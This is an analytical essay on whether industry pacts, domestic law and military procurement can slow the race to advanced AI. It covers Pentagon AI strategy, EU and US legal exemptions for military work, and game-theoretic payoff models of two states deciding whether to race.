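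Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is the only measure here that would limit speed directly. It would pause the development of advanced AI until safeguards are in place, according to the news site MeriTalk. Sanders has also called on Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international pause and to prohibit superintelligence. A statutory pause would largely solve the antitrust problem, for the reason Felstead gives, and would also bind companies that never signed a pact. But Trump has dismissed opposition to AI as a "SICK conspiracy" and argues that China would benefit from American restrictions, so he is unlikely to sign such a bill or enforce it vigorously.

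### Is the enforcer compromised?

One explanation for this record is that governments do not want to slow their own companies. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A state gains from its companies' lead over foreign rivals.
2. The state chooses when to enforce its rules.
3. It will therefore enforce them least where the lead matters most.

American officials assert the first premise themselves. The June order lists enhancing "our global AI dominance" among the aims of the government's cybersecurity work. In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) that his team wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" while making sure that companies did not collude. MeriTalk reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, said on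 23 September that the developers' commercial dominance was something to harness for military purposes. The NSA decides which models need special care, and it belongs to the Pentagon, which hopes to use them. A developer that joins the scheme also gives the government an early look at its models.

But a state that gains from a lead also suffers from a disaster, and may prefer to give up its lead to avoid one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster would be 30 times as bad for the state as losing its lead. If a rival state keeps racing, slowing the companies at home might reduce the chance of disaster only from 10 to 9 per cent. That reduction is worth 0.3 times the lead, so the state does not restrain them. If the rival slows down as well, the chance might fall to 4 per cent. That is worth 1.8 times the lead, so the state benefits from enforcement even if its lead disappears entirely.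 The same government could therefore be a bad enforcer of a domestic pact and a good enforcer of an international one. Stanley's own objection was to "unilateral disarmament", which on its face does not rule out a limit that China also accepts.

The second premise is mostly true of the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The executive branch's conduct in 2026 was also hard to predict. Weeks before the June order, the White House pulled an earlier version after technology leaders had gathered for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). The export controls lasted 18 days. Ferguson, whose commission Congress designed to be independent, said that the president would set the federal government's AI policy.

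Antitrust law is an exception, because private citizens and the states can enforce it without the federal government's consent. At present this works against restraint, since the September plaintiffs are suing over an alleged slowdown. But Congress could also pass a statute that limits development and lets states, or people exposed to the danger, sue a company that breaks the limit. The law could then be enforced even if an administration that favoured its own companies declined to act.

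The conclusion also assumes that enforcement reduces the state's lead, which it did not do in June. The Commerce Department acted against two of the most capable American models, although a simple reading of the argument implies it should have been most lenient with them. But keeping those models from foreigners protects the national lead, at least if the controls do not last long enough to ruin the company. A better conclusion is that a compromised state will readily use its powers to preserve its lead but will be reluctant to use them in ways that reduce it. The American record fits this well. The government has compelled a company to restrict access, but it has only asked companies to accept safety conditions and has not limited the speed of development.

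It also fits another explanation. The June order condemns "overly burdensome regulation" in general, and an administration with that outlook might refuse to limit AI development even without foreign competitors. A verifiable limit offered by China would help distinguish the two explanations. A government that cared only about its relative position should then be willing to bind its own companies, while one that objected to regulation as such would still refuse.

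Europe provides a weak test of this argument. It has no developer at the very front, so it has less of a lead to protect, and, as the argument predicts, it has adopted the most demanding binding rules of the governments considered here. But the European Union also regulates many industries in which its own companies are strong, so the lack of a leading AI developer may not explain its rules. The EU may also hesitate to order the withdrawal of an American model, because it wants to use what the American companies make. Regnier said that the Commission wanted the newest models in use in Europe, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had only just gained access to Mythos, which it uses to find vulnerabilities in European systems.

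### The reply from nuclear power and aviation

States do regulate industries their defence depends on. The US Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted civilian reactors and regulated their safety. Critics said it could not regulate safety properly while doing the other two jobs, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the new commission issued no operating licences for almost a year. So a state with a conflict of interest can still create an agency that does not share it. The June order did the reverse by putting the NSA's director in charge of deciding which AI models are dangerous enough to cover.

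The clearest case in aviation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded for 20 months from March 2019. The FAA did this even though Boeing is one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers and its European rival Airbus stood to gain from any interruption. This is strong evidence that a state will sometimes halt a national champion's most important product.

The grounding of the 737 MAX is weaker evidence that a state would halt an AI developer in time. The FAA acted only after two crashes had killed 346 people and China and the European Union had grounded the aircraft. Waiting for a second accident is tolerable in aviation because the first does not end the industry or the country. Foreign pressure would also be harder to apply to an AI developer. European regulators could ban the 737 MAX from European airspace, but the AI Act gives them little power over a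 model that a company trains in America and never puts on sale.

A halt to AI training could also affect the military more than earlier restrictions on civilian industries did. Grounding an airliner took no aircraft from the air force, and a pause in licensing civilian reactors did not stop the navy's reactors. Stanley said the Pentagon was building the companies' commercial models into its own work. A halt to training would therefore delay tools that Pentagon staff expect to use, unless the government exempted the models it wanted for itself.

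## What military participation is, and where the rules exempt it

How much a halt to AI training would hurt an armed force depends on where it gets its AI. A military can take part in the race as a customer, funder, operator or developer. Because it may play several of these roles at once, the tests below apply to each of its programmes separately.

| Degree | What the military does | Test | Effect of a pause among companies |
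|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys access to a company's model | Would the company have trained the model without the military's money? | It gets no better models until the pause ends |
| Funder | Pays a company to create a capability | Would the work stop if the military cancelled the contract? | Members must refuse the money, but a holdout can take it |
| Operator | Runs models on closed networks that it controls | Would the model keep running if the supplier withdrew? | It keeps the models it has but gets no better ones |
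| Developer | Trains its own frontier models | Could it train a better model after every company had stopped? | None, unless the pact also cuts off its chips or experts |

A pause in training slows a customer automatically, because there is nothing newer to buy. An operator is harder to slow because it usually holds a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. During a pause, an operator could run more copies, connect the model to better software, or adapt it with military data. This adaptation, called fine-tuning, does not make a military a frontier developer, since it starts from a model that somebody else paid to train.

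Military funding raises the penalty that a pact needs. In Worley's example, racing earns a company $2 trillion more than cooperating, whatever its rival does. If an armed force offers to repay the $1 trillion that a racing company spends on development, that advantage grows to $3 trillion, and the penalty must exceed $3 trillion. If the armed force also promises to pay the fine, no fine will deter the company.

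A military that trains its own models is not bound by the companies' agreement. It would still need chips and experts, which mostly come from the private sector, so an agreement that included chipmakers and cloud providers could slow it in principle. But the US government can use the Defense Production Act to require suppliers to fill its orders first, and a private agreement would give them no right to refuse.

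### What the Pentagon has ordered

The United States is a customer. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent senior Pentagon leaders a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He told them to make the armed forces "AI-first" and launched seven projects, each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months.

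| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Build AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-based simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more dynamic, with results that commanders can interpret |
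| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop AI agents for office work |

Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's digital and AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". Under a pact among the suppliers, the rule would have no effect if all of them paused, because no new models would come out, but if only some paused, it would favour the others. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Trump reinforced the rule in a national security memorandum of 5 June, which gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

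Another instruction required that, within 180 days, every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", the demand at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic. The clause limits a supplier's power to restrict how the military uses a model, but it does not oblige the supplier to train a better one, so a company could accept it and still join a pause.

In the memorandum's best-known sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. If Hegseth meant the word that way, he was accepting that the Pentagon would field systems that do not reliably do so. But he did not define it, and the sentence comes in a passage about how fast the department adopts technology, so he may have meant agreement within the bureaucracy. Basumallik and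 colleagues take the sentence as a sign that the Pentagon will put speed first when it weighs the security risks of AI. That seems right on either reading, because in the same document Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

Hegseth never mentioned AGI. He described a race to put AI into military use faster than an adversary can, and a military can do this entirely with models that companies built for other customers. The prospect of a large buyer for each new release still encourages the companies' race, but what Hegseth described does not show that the Pentagon has its own AGI project.

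### How far the United States has gone beyond buying

GenAI.mil gives the whole department access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon said on 23 September that up to 2 million people a week were using it, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used any AI in the department before, MeriTalk reported. The weekly figure counts someone who asks one question the same as someone who uses the system all day, so it is not comparable with counts of daily users. Two million is about two-thirds of the staff Hegseth wanted to reach.

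The Pentagon is probably an operator too. A letter published in July by the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a Pentagon announcement of 1 May about AI agreements for its classified networks. A closed network makes it harder for a supplier to see how the military uses a model. But the military may still be unable to run the model alone, since a contractor may host the system and hold the only usable copy of the weights. Whether the Pentagon passes the operator test therefore depends on the terms of each agreement.

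The Pentagon spends far more on autonomous weapons than on frontier models. It asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion in 2027, as Senator Joni Ernst noted at a hearing in May. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes her warning that the department was combining these weapons with AI targeting faster than it had expected when it wrote its directive on autonomous weapons. The contracts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025 to prototype uses of frontier AI were capped at $200 million each, while Hegseth's memorandum puts private investment in AI in the hundreds of billions. Cancelling those four contracts would hardly have stopped the companies' training runs, so for frontier models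 the Pentagon looks more like a customer than a funder.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is in the same position as the drones, because a limit on frontier training would barely affect most of its work. Its approved mission is to field cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, and small drones run on models far below the frontier. A government could therefore expand this work while keeping an AGI agreement in full. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, and a team called Project Agincourt is to make it ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team planned to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new unified command needs authorization from Congress, but the team's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing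 powers if Congress passed no legislation.

Oversight of military AI has grown more slowly than its use. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing the department's AI models, but Basumallik and colleagues note that it is not due until June 2027 and that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then, under the 30-day rule, staff could have been using some of those models for nearly two years. Congress defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excluded systems used only for research and testing, so if the Pentagon began to train a frontier model, it would not at first have to assess that model.

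### The committee on AGI

In Section 1535 of the defence authorization act for 2026, Congress required the secretary of defence to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a copy of the text in a public database of AI laws, names the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. The other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and several under secretaries. The committee must write a policy for adopting and governing systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it.

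The committee must also propose safeguards to keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". These safeguards would limit how AGI is used. Congress did not ask the committee to consider whether the United States should develop AGI more slowly, or what it would need from China in exchange. Every named member works in the Pentagon, and none of them has the job of arguing for a treaty.

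Nobody outside the department seems to know whether the committee has met. Basumallik and colleagues write that, as of 30 June, no public document showed that the Pentagon had set it up on time or held a first meeting. The law does not require an announcement, so the lack of a public record may mean little. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee on 3 March and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

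The committee has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of that report, which could show whether the committee has done anything. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

### China

The best public evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes from its purchasing records. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University, examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their institutes were the leading suppliers, but many private companies and civilian universities also won contracts. This fits China's policy of military-civil fusion, under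 which the armed forces draw on civilian technology, with the PLA acting as a customer and a funder.

The PLA can also become an operator without signing a contract. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download them and run them on a private network. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models. Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had earlier adapted an open model from the American company Meta for military questions. If Chinese companies joined a pause, the PLA would keep every model they had already published, and so would every other armed force. (Congress has barred the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's products.)

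These records can show that a unit bought a system, but not whether soldiers use it or how well it works, and the PLA does not advertise its most sensitive purchases. Public tenders also do not reveal how much compute the PLA controls or whether it has a secret training programme. American legislators evidently want better information. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee would have the Pentagon create a unit to monitor China's progress towards AGI for military and intelligence purposes. The proposal is not evidence that China is pursuing AGI for those purposes.

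### Does any military train its own frontier models?

Some armed forces train language models. The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, had been training one on intercepted Arabic conversations. That makes the unit an AI developer, but a specialized model is not evidence of frontier training, which takes far more chips. Building data centres for frontier training has become one of the largest investments any industry is making.

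The Pentagon's published strategy suggests that it will rely on companies to train frontier models. Hegseth promised to spend heavily on compute, but through partnerships that draw on private capital, and he did not order anyone in the Pentagon to train a frontier model. He did mention special initiatives in classified annexes, so we cannot rule out such a project from the public text. Other parts of a government might also train one. Hegseth told the Pentagon to use the computing platform of the Genesis Mission, a programme meant to train scientific models. It is run by the Energy Department, which also designs America's nuclear warheads. A restraint agreement that named only the armed forces would not cover that department.

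On the public record, the US military is a customer and probably an operator of frontier models. The Chinese military's position looks similar, except that it can use open models without buying them. It is not known whether either has secretly become a frontier developer. If neither has, a pact that stopped the leading companies would slow both militaries today, but it would also give each a reason to start its own programme.

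### Where the law exempts the military

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest exemption. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and it applies to private contractors as well as ministries. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells one system to both banks and armies must still obey the Act, and a military system later used for civilian purposes comes within the rules. But a developer that trained a separate version for a defence ministry could keep that version outside the Act.

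The military exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act refers to AI systems, whereas the Commission's strongest powers concern general-purpose models. Another exemption in the same article, for scientific research, mentions both systems and models. A lawyer could therefore argue that a general-purpose model remains subject to the Act even if only an army buys it. The Commission would have trouble winning that argument, because Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' control over national security, which is their sole responsibility under the EU treaties.

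The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Defence is excluded because the organization's founding statute of 1949 put it outside all the organization's work, not as a favour to AI developers. Removing the exclusion would not slow the race, because the convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a state can respect all of these while training AI as fast as it likes.

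American states face a constitutional barrier to regulating military AI. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has held that a state may not control the federal government's operations, and in 1920 it ruled that Maryland could not punish a postal driver for lacking a state driving licence. California therefore cannot make the Pentagon publish a safety plan under SB 53 unless Congress agrees. Contractors have less protection, because states may generally apply neutral laws to them. But in 1956 the Court ruled that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a builder working on an air force base, because the requirement would let the state second-guess the federal government's choice of contractor. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A state law that required a licence to train frontier models would be legally weak against a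 company training one for the Pentagon.

Congress could bind the Pentagon through the annual defence authorization act, which Basumallik and colleagues note is one of the few bills that Congress must pass. They also note that the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, began as a proposed amendment to one of these acts. A ban on military AI training runs above a set size could be introduced the same way. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons, which is a modest control over use, but the provisions that Basumallik and colleagues describe do not limit development.

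Whether the Sanders bill would do so is unclear. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as Sanders and Representative Greg Casar call it, would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, states that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, which it defines broadly enough to include systems that only match human abilities. It mentions no military exemption.

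That does not mean the Pentagon is covered. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government, and in 2019 the Supreme Court relied on this presumption to hold that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could challenge a patent through certain proceedings. "Entity" is a broader word and might include a government department, depending on how the bill defines it. The rest of the bill fits companies better than it fits the military. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a duty on firms to submit plans before development. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports prison terms for company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals, neither of which clearly describes a general.

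The new department would also have to enforce the ban against another department that answers to the same president. If Congress wants the ban to cover the Pentagon, it would do better to name the Pentagon in the bill. The question is not yet urgent, because the bill is still in committee and faces "long odds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

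### A classified contract during a pause

Suppose five companies promise one another that for a year none of them will train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Three months later the Pentagon gives one of them, company A, a classified contract to train a model using ten times that many operations in a secure data centre. The Pentagon pays all the costs, and A may not sell the model to anyone else.

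Company A has defected unless the pact exempts government work, because it promised not to train such a model, regardless of who pays. The Pentagon has not defected, because it never signed. It is a holdout acting as a funder, and it will become an operator when it receives the weights. It is not a developer as long as the run depends on A's engineers and methods, so the pact could still stop the project if A complied.

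The other four companies might never find out. A's staff could face prosecution for describing the work, and an evaluator without a security clearance could not enter the building, though a colleague might notice that some of the best engineers had stopped coming to meetings. If the four did learn enough to sue, the government could step in and ask the court to keep the evidence secret. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court found that secrets about a stealth aircraft made it impossible to decide fairly who had broken a contract, so it left both sides as they were before the suit. A similar result here would leave A with the money and its rivals without a remedy.

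Company A's position would be even stronger if the government had ordered it to do the work. The Defense Production Act protects a company from damages and penalties for acts that result from obeying an order issued under the Act. Lawyers could dispute whether the Act allows the government to demand a new training run, but A would be unlikely to raise that objection if it wanted the contract.

Public law would not fill the gap. SB 53 would not apply where it strictly conflicted with A's contract, and EU rules would probably exempt the model if it served only military purposes. Going by its sponsors' summary, the Sanders bill would treat A more strictly than any of these, because a company is certainly an "entity". The Pentagon could then avoid that stricter treatment by hiring A's engineers and running the project itself.

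The pact could allow defence work, but then every member would have a reason to seek a defence contract, and A's engineers would learn things from training a military model that they could use commercially when the pause ended. A ban would be clearer, but it would require companies to turn down a government that has already punished one supplier for refusing its terms. A more practical rule would require a member to withdraw from the pact before accepting such a contract, without having to give a reason. Because the law might bar a company from announcing even its withdrawal, each member could confirm every month that it was within the limit, and the others would treat a missing confirmation as a withdrawal.

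This would let the remaining members know that another member had probably resumed training, though it would not stop the Pentagon's model. They would then have to decide whether to keep pausing without that member.

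## Why militaries may race whatever industry agrees

A government that gave company A such a contract could defend it with a short argument:

1. AGI may give the state that has it a decisive military advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every other state.
2. A rival state may be trying to build it.
3. Nobody can confirm that the rival has stopped.
4. Coming second would be worse than sharing the risk of an accident.
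5. A military should therefore keep working towards AGI even if companies stop.

The claims about the advantage and the rival are hard to refute because they are only claims about what may be true. The argument for racing depends mostly on the comparison between coming second and sharing the risk, since these worries are a reason to race only if coming second would be worse.

### An advantage, a rival and no way to be sure

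*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions for a decisive advantage. The AI's military value must arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could match or interfere with a gradual improvement. The AI must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because no state dominates a rival that can still destroy its cities. Katzke and Futerman apply these conditions to superintelligence. They think the advantage from AGI might go to the state that spread the technology best through its economy, which may not be the state that built it first.

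A decisive advantage may also require a long lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI improving through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Long leads are hard to keep, because AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. The paper cites a five-step security scale on which the companies generally reach only the second or third step. A state that expected to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

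A defence planner can reply that it is worth spending a great deal of money to avoid even a small chance of being dominated, and that AI able to speed up AI research might turn a short lead into a long one. This is fair, but it also makes racing look more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI improving fast enough to be decisive would improve too fast for its makers to be confident of controlling it. It would also give a rival a reason to attack before the project was finished, particularly if the rival's spies could not copy the work. If they could, the leader would gain little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise warns that attacks on data centres and chip factories become thinkable once governments see AGI as decisive.

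The public record does not show that either the American or the Chinese military is training its own frontier model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not believe in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun, and they argued that a state can influence whether its rival joins one. A planner can answer that proof of a rival's effort may come too late, so a state must prepare for what its rival could do. But a state that races on suspicion confirms its rival's suspicions. American officials have since announced that they must win, which gave Beijing a reason to start racing if it was undecided in 2025.

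The claim that nobody can confirm a rival's restraint is too strong. Katzke and Futerman expect a secret project to be detectable from its energy use, buildings, supply chain and researchers' movements. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which looks doubtful now that the Pentagon buys the same models as everyone else. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues instead that mistrust blocks credible verification, presumably because a state that fears its rival will not want to admit that rival's inspectors. A state deciding whether to hold back does not need certainty, however, and how confident it must be depends on what it stands to lose.

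### Defeat or catastrophe

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that states have reason to fear coming second because defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate danger, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. The paper measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a positive number representing the strength of the rivalry. If both states have a capability of 10 and ψ is 1, each has a security of 0. If one slows to 8 for safety, its security falls to −2, so neither will slow down alone.

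But if both states slow to 8, each is back at 0 and has lost no security. The formula also has no term for the harm a catastrophe would do, so it cannot show that defeat would be worse than a catastrophe. The point about timing is doubtful for AGI, because a rival cannot win a war with AGI before building it, and the accident might happen while the rival is building it.

Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give a better defence of the fear. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build a superintelligence, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. If Washington considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build, because building halves the risk.

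By the same arithmetic, holding back would be safer if an agreement persuaded Washington that the chance of China building superintelligence was only 5 per cent, even for a government that thinks Chinese domination is as bad as extinction. The 10 per cent estimate may also be too low. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list dangers that would remain even if engineers solved the problem of control, including a preventive war, misuse by whoever commands the AI, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines.

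American officials had a similar dispute about the hydrogen bomb. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Advocates replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." President Truman sided with the advocates in 1950, so nobody found out whether waiting would have been safe.

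Even if every premise is true, a military should not necessarily ignore what companies agree, because the premises concern a rival state, and the case for racing that state depends largely on whose companies have stopped. If only American companies stopped, the Pentagon would have a stronger case for its own programme, because its suppliers would fall behind China's. If Chinese companies stopped too, the PLA would need time and many chips before it could train better models itself.

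### A game for two states

The companies' game gave each player 1 if both cooperated and 1 if both raced, with 3 for a company that raced alone and −1 for the company it beat. States compete for more than a market, so we can add three quantities. V is the extra value a state gets from winning alone, and D is what the loser additionally loses, such as its independence. C is the expected damage from a catastrophe, its probability times its severity, which each state suffers if either races. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

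| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −1 − D − C, 3 + V − C |
| **A races** | 3 + V − C, −1 − D − C | 1 − C, 1 − C |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by also holding back and 3 + V − C by racing, so racing is better only if 2 + V is greater than C. If B races, A suffers the expected harm C whether or not it races too, so C cancels out of the comparison, as it did for the companies. Racing is then better than holding back by 2 + D, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

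The next table gives A's payoffs when V is 4 and D is 6, first with a moderate expected loss from catastrophe and then with a high one.

| | C = 5, B holds back | C = 5, B races | C = 10, B holds back | C = 10, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1 | −12 | 1 | −17 |
| **A races** | 2 | −4 | −3 | −9 |

When C is 5, A does better by racing no matter what B does. Both states therefore race and get −4 each, although they could have had 1 each if neither had raced. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, so the states, unlike Worley's companies, have a reason to want an enforceable agreement.

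When C is 10, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because stopping alone would lower a state's payoff from −9 to −17. The outcome depends on trust. A should hold back if it thinks the probability that B will do so is greater than (2 + D) / (C + D − V), which is two-thirds with these numbers.

The loser's extra loss, D, does not affect the temptation to race against a state that is holding back, but it strongly affects how sure a state must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back itself. If D rises from 6 to 14, A must be 80 per cent sure of B's restraint, whereas if D falls to 0, A needs to be only one-third sure. A government can therefore make restraint more likely by reducing what its rival would lose if the agreement failed, even if it cannot change the risk of catastrophe.

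Katzke and Futerman reach a more hopeful result using their own payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the state left behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But the threshold is this low because being left behind is only one unit worse than a mutual race. That small difference is hard to reconcile with their assumption that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case.

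Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0, while each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Their case against racing therefore depends on a state's choice being able to change what its rival does, which the table leaves out. Such influence is plausible when preparations take years and each side can watch the other, but less so when both work in secret.

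### When a second racer makes things worse

The payoffs so far assume that a second racer adds no danger. That is unlikely, because a state with nobody close behind it can spend more time on safety, and in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues each extra team raises the risk. Let E be the expected harm to a state from the risk it adds by joining the race. Joining lets the state avoid the loser's fate, a gain of 2 + D, but it also suffers E. If E is greater than 2 + D, the state does better to stop even if its rival continues.

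That requires a large extra risk, because with D at 6, E must be more than 8. If a catastrophe would cost each state 100 units and a lone racer creates a 10 per cent chance of one, the second racer must raise that chance above 18 per cent. No increase would be enough for a government that is sure the loser will be conquered and thinks conquest is as bad as extinction, because D is then as large as the whole cost of a catastrophe.

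Stopping alone therefore makes sense only for a state that thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than defeat, or that doubts defeat would be total. The physicist Arthur Compton held the first view. Katzke and Futerman quote him as thinking, when some feared the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, that it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Few defence ministries would say the same, but a ministry could easily come to doubt that its rival's AGI would be decisive.

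If the extra risk is large and C is greater than 2 + V, each state should hold back whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty. If the risk is large but C is less than 2 + V, the game becomes Chicken. Each state wants to race alone, but would rather give way than have both race. Jervis describes how players of Chicken try to convince each other that they cannot be persuaded to give way, sometimes by pretending not to understand the danger. A general who announces that his country will race regardless may therefore be trying to make the other side stop. An outsider could not easily tell this bluff from a real inability to change course.

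### The security dilemma

Two states can end up racing even if both would prefer to hold back and neither wants a war or a lead. This can happen because of what Jervis and other international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy strong enough to keep trade routes open. Such a navy could also cut off any other country's trade, so Britain threatened others whether it meant to or not.

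Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and on whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. He combines these two factors into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous, because peaceful states must arm and act like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but states can probably all be fairly secure |
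| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, and states get some warning of it | Doubly stable |

Offensive and defensive uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart. A model that can find flaws in software will help its owner both to repair American networks and to break into Chinese ones, and a foreign analyst looking at the data centre cannot tell which the owner intends. Commercial use makes this harder still. Jervis notes that states are most alarmed by roads and railways with no commercial value, because only an army could want them. Almost every large data centre has a commercial use, so a rival that sees one being built gets little warning of a military project.

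It is harder to say whether AI favours attack. If the first AGI would be decisive, a state's only protection would be to build it first, and the United States and China would be in the doubly dangerous world. But both have nuclear weapons, and Jervis treats the ability to retaliate after any attack as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. As long as that ability survives, a state that falls behind in AI is not defenceless against its rival.

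Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. AI could help militaries analyze intelligence to locate submarines and mobile missiles, which would make a disarming first strike more attractive. Swarms of autonomous weapons could attack the systems that command a nuclear force. A government could put its missiles on hair-trigger alert even if it wrongly believed the other side had such abilities.

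This suggests one way to lower D without slowing AI. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less reason to panic. By the same logic, the United States would benefit somewhat if China's nuclear forces were safe from AI-assisted attack, because China would need less trust to hold back if it could survive coming second. But many American planners would be reluctant to give up the option of disarming China in a war.

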